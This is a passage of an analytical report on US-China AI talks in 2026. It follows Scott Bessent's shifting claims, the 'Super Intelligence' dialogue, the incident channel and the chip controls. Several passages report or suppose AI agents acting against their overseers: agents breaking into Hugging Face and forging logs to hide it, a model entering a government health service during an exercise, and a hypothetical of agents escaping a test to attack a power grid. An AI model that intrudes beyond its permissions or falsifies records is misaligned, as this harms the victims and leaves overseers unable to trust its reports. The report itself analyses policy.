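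The next day a reporter from the Japanese broadcaster TV Asahi asked the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether the leaders had agreed on anything about AI. He replied only that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*). Shortly before midnight the ministry published a much longer text, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), which covered Taiwan, Iran, Ukraine, trade, student exchanges and the leaders' visit to the Temple of Heaven, but not AI.

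The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 17 May, also omits AI. It lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards to manage trade and investment. When the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked Guo about the fact sheet on 18 May, he described planned dialogue on diplomacy, trade, military matters and law enforcement but again did not mention AI, according to the ministry's transcript.

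CCTV raised the subject on 19 May, and this time Guo had an answer. He said that Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges on AI" and agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue, according to the ministry's transcript. Chinese spokespeople often make announcements in reply to questions from state media, so Beijing had probably decided by then to confirm the talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from July, notes that Beijing had presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the American government had still not issued a statement of its own.

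The earlier omissions do not mean that the leaders avoided AI, since both governments left out subjects that did not suit them. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* notes that the Chinese texts omitted rare earths, on which the White House said China had made commitments, and that the White House omitted Taiwan, which Beijing called the most important issue. Timing may also explain the first omission. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about AI "last night", which suggests the evening of the state banquet, several hours after the Chinese readout came out. But Wang and the White House both wrote later and could easily have included a firm agreement. More likely, the leaders had agreed in general terms to talk, and their officials had settled little else.

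Bessent gave the AI agreement more weight than the White House did. In Paris on 19 May he told Lawder that the summit's most important achievements were the arrangements for trade, investment and AI, all of which needed further negotiation. The White House had listed the trade and investment arrangements but not the one for AI.

### Guo's terms and Bessent's

Guo called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" without ranking them. Bessent had used a similar phrase, "two AI superpowers", but just after calling the United States the undisputed leader and China "substantially behind".

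Guo said they needed to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI" for "the common welfare of the international community". That could cover almost anything, including China's complaint that export controls hold back its development, and he named no threat or safeguard. Bessent had spoken of a protocol to stop non-state actors from getting powerful models, a goal narrow enough that officials could, in principle, tell whether they had achieved it. A spokesman announcing talks would not normally set out a negotiating position, so Guo's vagueness is weak evidence that Beijing rejected Bessent's aim, though it does show that Beijing had not publicly accepted it.

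The ministry's transcripts for 14, 15, 18 and 19 May contain no question about Bessent's claim that the American lead made the talks possible, and Guo did not volunteer a reply. The nearest thing to a reply was a June commentary on AI in the party newspaper People's Daily. According to the South China Morning Post, it again described the countries as two major AI powers with broad common interests, which avoids the question of who is ahead, and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" that would divide the world into rival spheres of influence.

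Around the start of September, a blog affiliated with Chinese state media came closer to an answer. It criticised Anthropic and argued that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models, according to the Reuters report *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). The same ceiling for both countries on what models may do would restrict the leading country first and let the other catch up, so an American negotiator who believed the United States was ahead would have reason to resist it.

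Beijing also did not want other countries to think it was settling the future of AI with Washington alone. On 5 June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Quartz reported that at a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi presented China as the main champion of open-source AI and promised training for developing countries. At the conference, 29 countries joined a new AI cooperation organisation headquartered in the city.

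Xi's promise made Bessent's aim harder to achieve. In the Paris interview, Bessent had named both Mythos and DeepSeek's tools as examples of what non-state actors should not obtain, whereas on CNBC five days earlier he had named only American models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so this wider version of the protocol would require restricting the kind of model that Xi was offering to the rest of the world.

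Trump's own comments were a bigger problem for Bessent's argument. In the Fox interview, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* transcribes, he said the United States was leading "by a lot" and that this had surprised Xi. The Chinese texts record no such surprise. When the interviewer asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, Trump said it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other", though he added that he did want some. Bessent thought the American lead made it possible to discuss safety, but Trump, who was just as sure of that lead, still thought competition was an obstacle.

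### The senators

Just after the summit, Semafor asked three senators about the planned talks, and their answers did not divide by party. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former State Department official, was open to the idea because the two most powerful countries need some basic relationship, but he wanted more detail first. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration. He hoped for "some kind of international agreement" and said AI would threaten both countries' cultures, a different concern from Bessent's fear of hackers.

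Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opposed the talks for now. He doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. In April, American officials had similarly accused Chinese companies of copying AI models, an accusation Guo called "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

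The risk Blumenthal described depends on what the two sides discuss. Details of how laboratories guard their model weights could help a spy far more than a comparison of how they check customers. Cancelling the talks would not stop the copying that American companies complain about, which took place through accounts on the companies' ordinary services while there were no official talks. Blumenthal's doubts about trust are harder to answer, because neither government had proposed a way to check the other's promises.

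The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to a treaty, but Bessent and other officials could hold talks and agree on voluntary practices without it. Congress would have a larger role if the protocol required new laws for American developers, but Bessent had said that everything the developers did was voluntary.

### From summer to September

The delay can be measured against a forecast Bessent made in Paris on 19 May. He told Lawder that American and Chinese officials would probably begin consulting on guardrails in four to eight weeks, between 16 June and 14 July.

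A week after that period ended, Reuters reported that the governments planned to hold the talks in September (*US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Five people familiar with the plans said the meeting would probably take place before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, and four of them said Bessent would lead the American side. The two governments had not settled the date, place, agenda or other participants, and three of the sources said preparations were at an early stage.

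Bessent's forecast of consultations came true at best partly. Officials did hold preparatory meetings, but he had said the consultations were meant to stop the spread of powerful models, and in late July the two governments still had no agreed agenda for discussing that.

One of the sources attributed the wait to Chinese authorities, who expected to deliberate for another month before choosing which officials from which ministries to send. The source also said China wanted real technical discussions, not political ones. Analysts told Reuters that Beijing's priorities were Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. The last two concern American policy, and the list does not include criminals.

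Choosing a ministry was difficult because, according to the Asia Society analysis, no Chinese agency has both the technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate about frontier models. The Cyberspace Administration regulates algorithms and online content, the industry ministry handles technical standards, the national planning agency coordinates computing infrastructure, and the science ministry funds research. Several Chinese institutes can test models for dangerous abilities, but they cannot make commitments for the government. China's AI safety association, a network that includes many of these institutes, does no testing of its own.

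Asia Society finds the same gap in Washington. The Commerce Department's CAISI knows most about testing models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The White House pushed out CAISI's new director in April after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. CAISI and Britain published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the pause was short or incomplete. Bessent had the president's trust but only a small staff to coordinate all the agencies that wanted a place in the talks.

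American policy was also changing while the two sides prepared. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of the most capable models. Developers could give agencies access to a model up to 30 days before its release, and the agencies would use secret tests to decide which models counted as the most capable. By early September, the government had not published the criteria for the reviews. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. An American delegation would have struggled to address that concern at a meeting in June or July.

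Trade disputes may have added to the delay. In late July Bessent and Greer spoke with He Lifeng by video for more than an hour. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* calls the conversation cordial. Bessent's statement afterwards covered rare earths, farm products and the new trade and investment boards, but did not mention AI. A person familiar with the talks warned that China's "continued escalations" would have consequences. The same week, the administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters.

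Bessent himself added to the tension on 21 July, the day of the Reuters report, when Fox Business asked him about the AI talks. He did not confirm them, but he said American officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones and called this unacceptable. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that can identify its source, and he was presumably referring to distillation. The accusation may have been fair, but it was poor preparation for a discussion of shared best practices.

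Reuters had reported that Washington was also holding off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions. Chinese officials repeatedly stressed the importance of the AI talks in the preparatory meetings and saw them as a major result to present at the leaders' September summit, according to three of Chen's sources. This gave Beijing a reason to hold the first session close to Xi's visit, even if it could have met sooner.

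Neither government publicly explained the delay. The best-supported cause is the search for the right ministries, which a person with knowledge of the planning described at the time. The evidence that Beijing was losing interest is much weaker. China had announced the dialogue first and kept raising it in private, while Washington had not formally announced it.

### Who would sit opposite Bessent

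Liao Min, the vice finance minister who had taken part in preparations before the summit, was too junior to be Bessent's formal counterpart. By early September, according to Chen, there were two officials who might lead the Chinese side of the talks. He Lifeng was the obvious choice because he was already Bessent's counterpart in the economic talks. The alternative was Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and confidant of Xi who coordinates China's policy on technology, AI and semiconductors.

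Ding outranks He Lifeng because he sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. Ding's appointment would have suggested that Beijing regarded AI as a strategic subject in its own right. It would also have put the talks under someone with authority over the science ministry and China's large state research programmes. But Ding did not have He's working relationship with Bessent, and the Chinese readout of 14 May lists He, but not Ding, among the officials who attended the leaders' talks.

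With He in charge, the two sides could begin talks quickly, but AI would remain linked to the negotiations over tariffs and rare earths. His background was in economic policy, so the technical quality of the talks would depend on which specialists came with him. The Asia Society analysis suggests watching for Zeng Yi, a scientist who runs a Beijing institute for AI safety and has advised the United Nations.

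The science officials who might join the talks were Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science and technology adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science minister. They were already in direct contact. Kratsios said on 1 September that he had held a "great" meeting with Yin during a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina. China also signed American-backed principles at the summit that discourage AI-specific rules. That week Bessent described his own exchanges on AI with Chinese officials at a G20 finance meeting as "limited".

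Kratsios would bring knowledge of American technology policy, but he had worked mainly on promoting AI. The Asia Society analysis finds little sign that he had focused on governing frontier models. In June, he had also accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model.

In the meantime, some discussion took place through unofficial contacts. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, was asking Chinese contacts what they thought of American proposals. In late August, officials and outside experts discussed guardrails at a meeting in Beijing, according to a social media post by Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who took part.

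### The September date

On 4 September Chen reported that the governments were preparing to meet in mid-September. One of her two sources described a broader American agenda than the one Bessent had given in May. Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks carried out by AI, and had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. It also wanted to raise distillation and the possibility of a Chinese model as capable as Mythos.

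An incident that OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed in late August helps explain the new emphasis. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software as a person would.) Keeping models away from criminals would not have prevented this, because the agents were acting without human direction. The incident, caused by an American company's models, was the kind the two governments might need to warn each other about.

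The proposal for laboratories to police themselves matched Bessent's preference for voluntary cooperation but was less likely to satisfy Beijing, which already imposed legal requirements on its own developers and had doubts about American regulation. Paul Triolo told Chen that it was "now or never", though in July he had expected the first meeting to do little more than define a frontier model.

The administration did not confirm the date. A Treasury spokesperson told Chen that the two sides "may meet in October" to discuss AI, and the White House at first declined to comment. In an updated version of the story, published by 7 September as Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), an official at the White House said that no meeting about AI was planned for the middle of the month.

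The official denied only that a meeting was planned for those weeks, and the Treasury implied in its answer that the dialogue was still going ahead. Chen's sources had warned that the agenda and participants could change, and they may have described a plan that the White House had not approved or had already rescheduled. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York later that month, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington.

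## What became of Bessent's claims, September to December 2026

A week before the New York talks, the heads of the leading American AI companies publicly asked for slower development, which Bessent had never proposed. In the argument that followed, his view of the American lead was one of three, alongside the president's and Anthropic's.

### The calls to slow down

Alarm had been growing since Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could end the world if it got out of control. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement supporting a coordinated slowdown. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX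 and Demis Hassabis of Google said the same day that they agreed.

Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. He also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He therefore wanted Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

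Trump rejected the idea the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some guardrails were possible but named none, and blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

Trump, Amodei and Bessent all believed that the United States was ahead and should stay there. Bessent thought the lead allowed Washington to discuss safety with Beijing. Amodei wanted the United States to slow down somewhat while chip controls kept China from catching up. Trump treated any slowdown as a benefit to China and did not say how large the lead would have to be for him to accept one. His position was the hardest to combine with Bessent's, because Washington has little to offer in a negotiation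 if it can never risk its lead.

Beijing objected too. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about Amodei's essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Guo's reply, as quoted, did not oppose slowing down, though some reports presented it that way. Amodei had asked Washington to keep chips from China, which is enough to explain the reaction. Beijing may have been rejecting Amodei's terms rather than a slower pace, though it did not offer to slow down itself.

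On 15 September, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant global cooperation on AI safety was unlikely before a major incident. Less than two weeks later, Washington and Beijing agreed to warn each other about incidents, a small form of cooperation that required neither country to slow its AI development.

### Bessent's statement of 16 September

Bessent did not publicly side with either Trump or the company heads that week. Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that he told Congress on 15 September that Chinese companies were distilling closed American models, and that the United States needed more open-source models of its own to compete.

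The next day he told Axios in a statement that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussions on "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that he expected the coming talks to cover both open and closed-weight models.

In May, Bessent said the talks were possible *because* the United States was in the lead. The September statement still put the lead first but no longer gave it as the reason for talking. A single conjunction in a prepared statement is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, but he did not repeat the May explanation in his reported remarks that autumn, and in October he gave a different one.

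Bessent's inclusion of open-weight models filled a large gap in his CNBC answer, in which he had named only American models whose developers already guarded the weights. But a day earlier he had told Congress that he wanted Americans to build an open-weight industry. Any rule that the two governments agreed on for such models would also restrict that industry, because criminals can download an American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one.

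Bessent did not explain what he meant by "bifurcation". The word usually refers to the world's technology splitting into separate American and Chinese systems. The People's Daily had warned against such a split in June, using the phrase "AI Iron Curtain", so Bessent had taken up an aim that Beijing already professed. American export controls work against that aim, since Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips have more reason to build their systems around Huawei's.

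### The New York talks

Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. On Sunday evening the two Americans spoke to reporters in the lobby of JPMorgan Chase, which had received early access to Mythos. Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). He wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers"; he had previously spoken of two superpowers without ranking them.

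The protocol Bessent had described in May was supposed to stop criminals from getting powerful models. A notification mechanism does not do that, because an alert comes only after something has gone wrong. Such a mechanism is much easier to agree on, though, because it does not require laboratories to change how they work or governments to inspect each other's companies. The idea also predated the New York talks, since the governments had reportedly been discussing an AI hotline in May.

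China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Four days later, Chinese commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said that the governments had held their "first dialogue" on AI in New York, as part of their eighth round of economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). By this count, the talks began four months after Bessent announced them in May, and close to the date that a White House official had denied.

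The commerce ministry's wording also indicated that Bessent's counterpart, at least for the time being, would be He Lifeng. Beijing had used him and the existing trade channel instead of Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates its technology policy. AI therefore stayed on the same agenda as tariffs and rare earths. Chris McGuire had feared that Beijing would seek concessions on chips in such talks.

### The White House summit and the two names

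Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the passage from each document. The two are nearly identical but differ in the name of the technology and one preposition.

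The American text calls the forum the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and says its next exchange will take place "by" November, while the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue and says "in" November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also refers to a "next round", so both governments seem to have counted the New York discussion as the first.

Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun promoting "super intelligence" on social media. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term, but Beijing did not use it in its announcement. The White House also announced that Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September replacing the old term.

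The difference is mostly a matter of wording, since the administration uses "super intelligence" for the same technology that everyone else calls AI. But researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than any human. An official who read "SI incident" in that sense might conclude that an accident with an ordinary model did not need reporting. Neither government published a definition, although a single line could prevent this misreading.

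*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had concentrated on the incident channel in the talks before the summit. He got that channel, but the AI passages in the two announcements do not mention a protocol, best practices, open-weight models or non-state actors. Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

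Officials on both sides then set limits on what the dialogue could become. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

In Beijing on 28 September, a foreign reporter told Guo that the new mechanism looked more American than Chinese. The reporter said China had long argued for broad international rules, while the United States preferred a narrow arrangement about safety and warnings. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), Guo did not say whether China had changed its position. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue.

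The reporter's description was fair. An incident channel between two governments is close to what Washington wanted, and it includes none of the global rules Beijing had been asking for. But Beijing gave up little by accepting it, since it can still pursue a larger UN role.

### A new explanation for China's interest

In an interview that Axios published on 3 October, Bessent gave a new reason for Beijing's interest in talks. He thought the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". As an example, he said the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and that this had helped change minds in Beijing (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

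In May, on one reading of his words, Bessent implied that Beijing wanted to talk because it was behind. In October, he thought nearly the opposite, that Beijing wanted to talk because its own models had become strong enough to harm China. If the October explanation is right, Chinese interest in the talks should grow as Chinese models improve, whether or not the US keeps its lead.

The October explanation also fits other evidence better. China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools that same month, and it could fear criminals whichever country is ahead. But the explanation was an American official's reading of Chinese motives, and Beijing had not confirmed it. Brown notes that China's spy chief had warned in September about a different danger, the use of AI for "cognitive" warfare against the government. A ruling party worried about losing control of information may want something quite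 different from the talks than Bessent, who was worried about banks.

Bessent estimated that many Chinese models were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones and were "without guardrails". He did not say what he was measuring, and there is no agreed way to express a model's power as a percentage. In May he had stressed how far behind China was, but this remark shows that he now saw danger in models nearly as good as the best.

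According to Bessent, the New York talks covered AI agents that nobody controls and non-state actors who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. The purpose he had given for the protocol in May was now one of several subjects. Axios reported that he planned to propose a notification process and expected Beijing to agree, although the governments had announced the channel a week earlier. He may have recorded the interview before the summit or meant the channel's detailed procedures.

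His remarks on innovation had shifted too. "We want safe acceleration," he said. Government reviews of new models remained voluntary, but the administration reserved the right to intervene if a laboratory pressed ahead despite safety concerns. He also thought the country needed to worry more about "resilience and defense", not only the "hard scramble to the frontier". When the interviewer raised the company heads' fear of losing control of their models, Bessent replied that "they should slow down".

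That was striking three weeks after Trump had refused a slowdown, but it did not answer the company heads' request. They wanted a *coordinated* slowdown, because a laboratory that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the others. Telling the people at each laboratory to follow their own consciences does not solve this problem. Bessent said that they had to take responsibility, and did not offer to organise anything for them.

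### The November speech

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York at the gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American group that promotes contact between the two countries. He was to join Trump in Shenzhen the following week for the leaders' third meeting of the year. Most of the speech concerned trade. He said the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple", meaning to depend less on China without ending trade with it (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)).

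He was more specific about AI than he had been on CNBC. He expected the governments to share "best practices" for checking advanced models before developers release them and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". They were also setting up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their own models. The dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September he had wanted to avoid a "bifurcation" of the two systems. Preventing a misunderstanding is a more modest aim and does not conflict with export controls.

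Bessent was still using the phrase "best practices" from May, and he had given it some content. But six months after first announcing the exchange, he still described it as something he *expected* the two sides to do. He also called it an exchange rather than a protocol. In an exchange, each government describes how it tests models and remains free to ignore the other's methods.

Even a simple exchange would be difficult in practice for American officials, because under Trump's June executive order, agencies use secret tests to decide which models count as the most capable. Showing those tests to Beijing would make it easier for developers to prepare for them. Officials could still discuss general methods, such as how to build a simulated network or how much effort testers should spend trying to get past a model's safeguards. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Washington think tank Brookings, thinks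 cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but he warns that distrust could hold back even those.

Published accounts of the speech do not mention non-state actors or any claim that the American lead made the talks possible. Bessent told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide. He had spoken in May of spreading American practices and values to the world, but by November he described two governments that would keep disagreeing and still needed to manage the risks. The audience may explain part of the change, since a gala for people who favour contact with China calls for a different tone from a business programme.

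### Shenzhen and the military claim

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the annual Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day, after returning.

Bessent said that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He added that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement.

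The AsiaOne report cites no written text for this agreement, only what Bessent said. China had long argued that AI should stay under human control, as the foreign reporter reminded Guo in September. That principle concerns AI in general, not armed forces in particular, so Bessent may have been applying it to the military, or describing something the leaders had said but not written down.

Bessent's record gives some reason to take him seriously. In May he correctly announced the AI talks five days before either government confirmed them. A later meeting is enough to confirm an announcement of talks, but a promise about weapons is harder to check because it depends on exact wording, and Bessent gave several versions in the same interview. He first said humans would be involved in *any* military decision, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no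 "major military operation" should be launched without a human.

These versions would allow very different weapons. If a general orders an attack with drones that choose their own targets, the last version permits it because a human launched the operation. The first version would require a person to take part in each decision to fire. Most of the dispute over autonomous weapons concerns cases like this, and Bessent's words do not settle it.

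The closest precedent is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The claim from Shenzhen covers far more weapons but is less well documented, because the two governments put the Lima statement in writing, while this claim rests on Bessent's spoken account. The claim also seems inconsistent with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which began partly because the company wanted to rule out the use of its models in autonomous weapons.

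### The lead, "dangerous" models and new chip rules

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers were already using in cyberattacks. In May he had argued that the lead made talks with China possible.

He has a point, since a lead gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. But the lead protects only those who fix them in time.

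Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new rules also covered chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent told CNBC, "The remote access has been curtailed." McGuire had named remote access in the spring as one of the gaps Washington should close.

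In May, Bessent had answered a question about Nvidia's H200 by saying that chip licences were a matter for the Commerce Department, but in November he discussed them freely. He said the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence. Chinese companies had ordered few of them, he said, because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". He also played down his differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, over chip restrictions, saying that everyone in the administration followed the president's instructions.

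The timing offers some evidence on whether a harder line on technology makes safety talks more difficult, as Paul Triolo argued in May. Washington tightened the chip rules on a Monday and Xi still discussed AI with Trump that Thursday, so the new rules did not prevent a conversation between the leaders. They may have hindered talks between the officials and engineers who would have to do the detailed work.

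In September, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute had described the difficulty from Beijing's side. If Washington wants help with the safety of frontier models while restricting the computing power needed to build them, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Bessent's answer in November amounted to a warning channel and an exchange of testing methods, which don't depend on chips. Beijing has an interest in both, but neither gives it what it has asked for since 2024.

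### The missing session and the undefined incident

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, the governments had announced no separate date for it, and neither appears to have reported a session since. They may have let the deadline pass, or they may regard the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and Beijing had already counted part of a trade round as the first session. If so, the second session was a conversation between the two presidents, which is a poor setting for comparing test methods.

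Neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident, or what either should do after receiving an alert. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, but in November he spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models.

These definitions would treat some incidents differently. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident probably did not threaten American or Chinese national security, so the September definition would exclude it. Under the November definition, Washington might have to tell Beijing about it because the model was American.

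The November definition works badly for open-weight models, which Bessent called dangerous. If a criminal downloaded a Chinese model and used it to attack an American bank, the bank would find out first, and neither Beijing nor the developer would know about it. A rule that each government reports incidents involving its own country's models would make Beijing responsible for reporting an attack it didn't know about. It would make more sense for whichever government discovers an incident to report it.

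In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche cites Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model, EconoTimes reports. But he argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

To illustrate his worry, suppose that agents from an American laboratory escape during a test and break into a Chinese power company. Beijing would see an intrusion from American computers. A call from Washington explaining the accident would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered the attack would tell the same story. Washington would therefore need to send evidence, such as the laboratory's records of what the agents had done. Even records sent in good faith might be false, because agents can forge logs, as those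 that broke into Hugging Face in July did.

LaRoche's objection therefore goes beyond missing paperwork. A telephone line can be ready in weeks, but it would be useful only if the two countries agreed on evidence, and that requires their engineers to work through cases like this one in advance. This would be a sensible task for the dialogue and would fit Chan's advice to start small, although records of a real incident could contain the sensitive details he expects both governments to withhold.

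Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that they will probably make the final decisions there on the planned tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce. Neither government has announced any plan for AI at the meeting. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

The table compares what he said on CNBC in May with his later statements.

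| Claim in May | September and early October | November | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The United States leads in AI. | It "remains the leader"; many Chinese models are 80 to 90 percent as powerful. | American laboratories must maintain their lead. | Kept |
| The lead makes talks possible. | The two countries share risks, and China has discovered how powerful its own models are. | The two countries must manage risks despite their differences; the lead is a defence against Chinese models. | Dropped |
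| The two countries will set up a best-practices protocol. | They agree on a dialogue and an incident channel. | They expect to exchange practices for testing models and keeping humans in command. | Changed |
| The protocol will keep powerful models from non-state actors. | Non-state actors are one subject of the talks, along with uncontrolled agents. | Accounts of the 10 November speech do not mention them; on 20 November he warns of Chinese models used in cyberattacks. | Changed |
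| Safety measures must not stifle innovation. | The aim is "safe acceleration"; laboratories that fear losing control "should slow down". | Developers should test advanced models before release, and American laboratories should stay ahead. | Kept, with more weight on safety |
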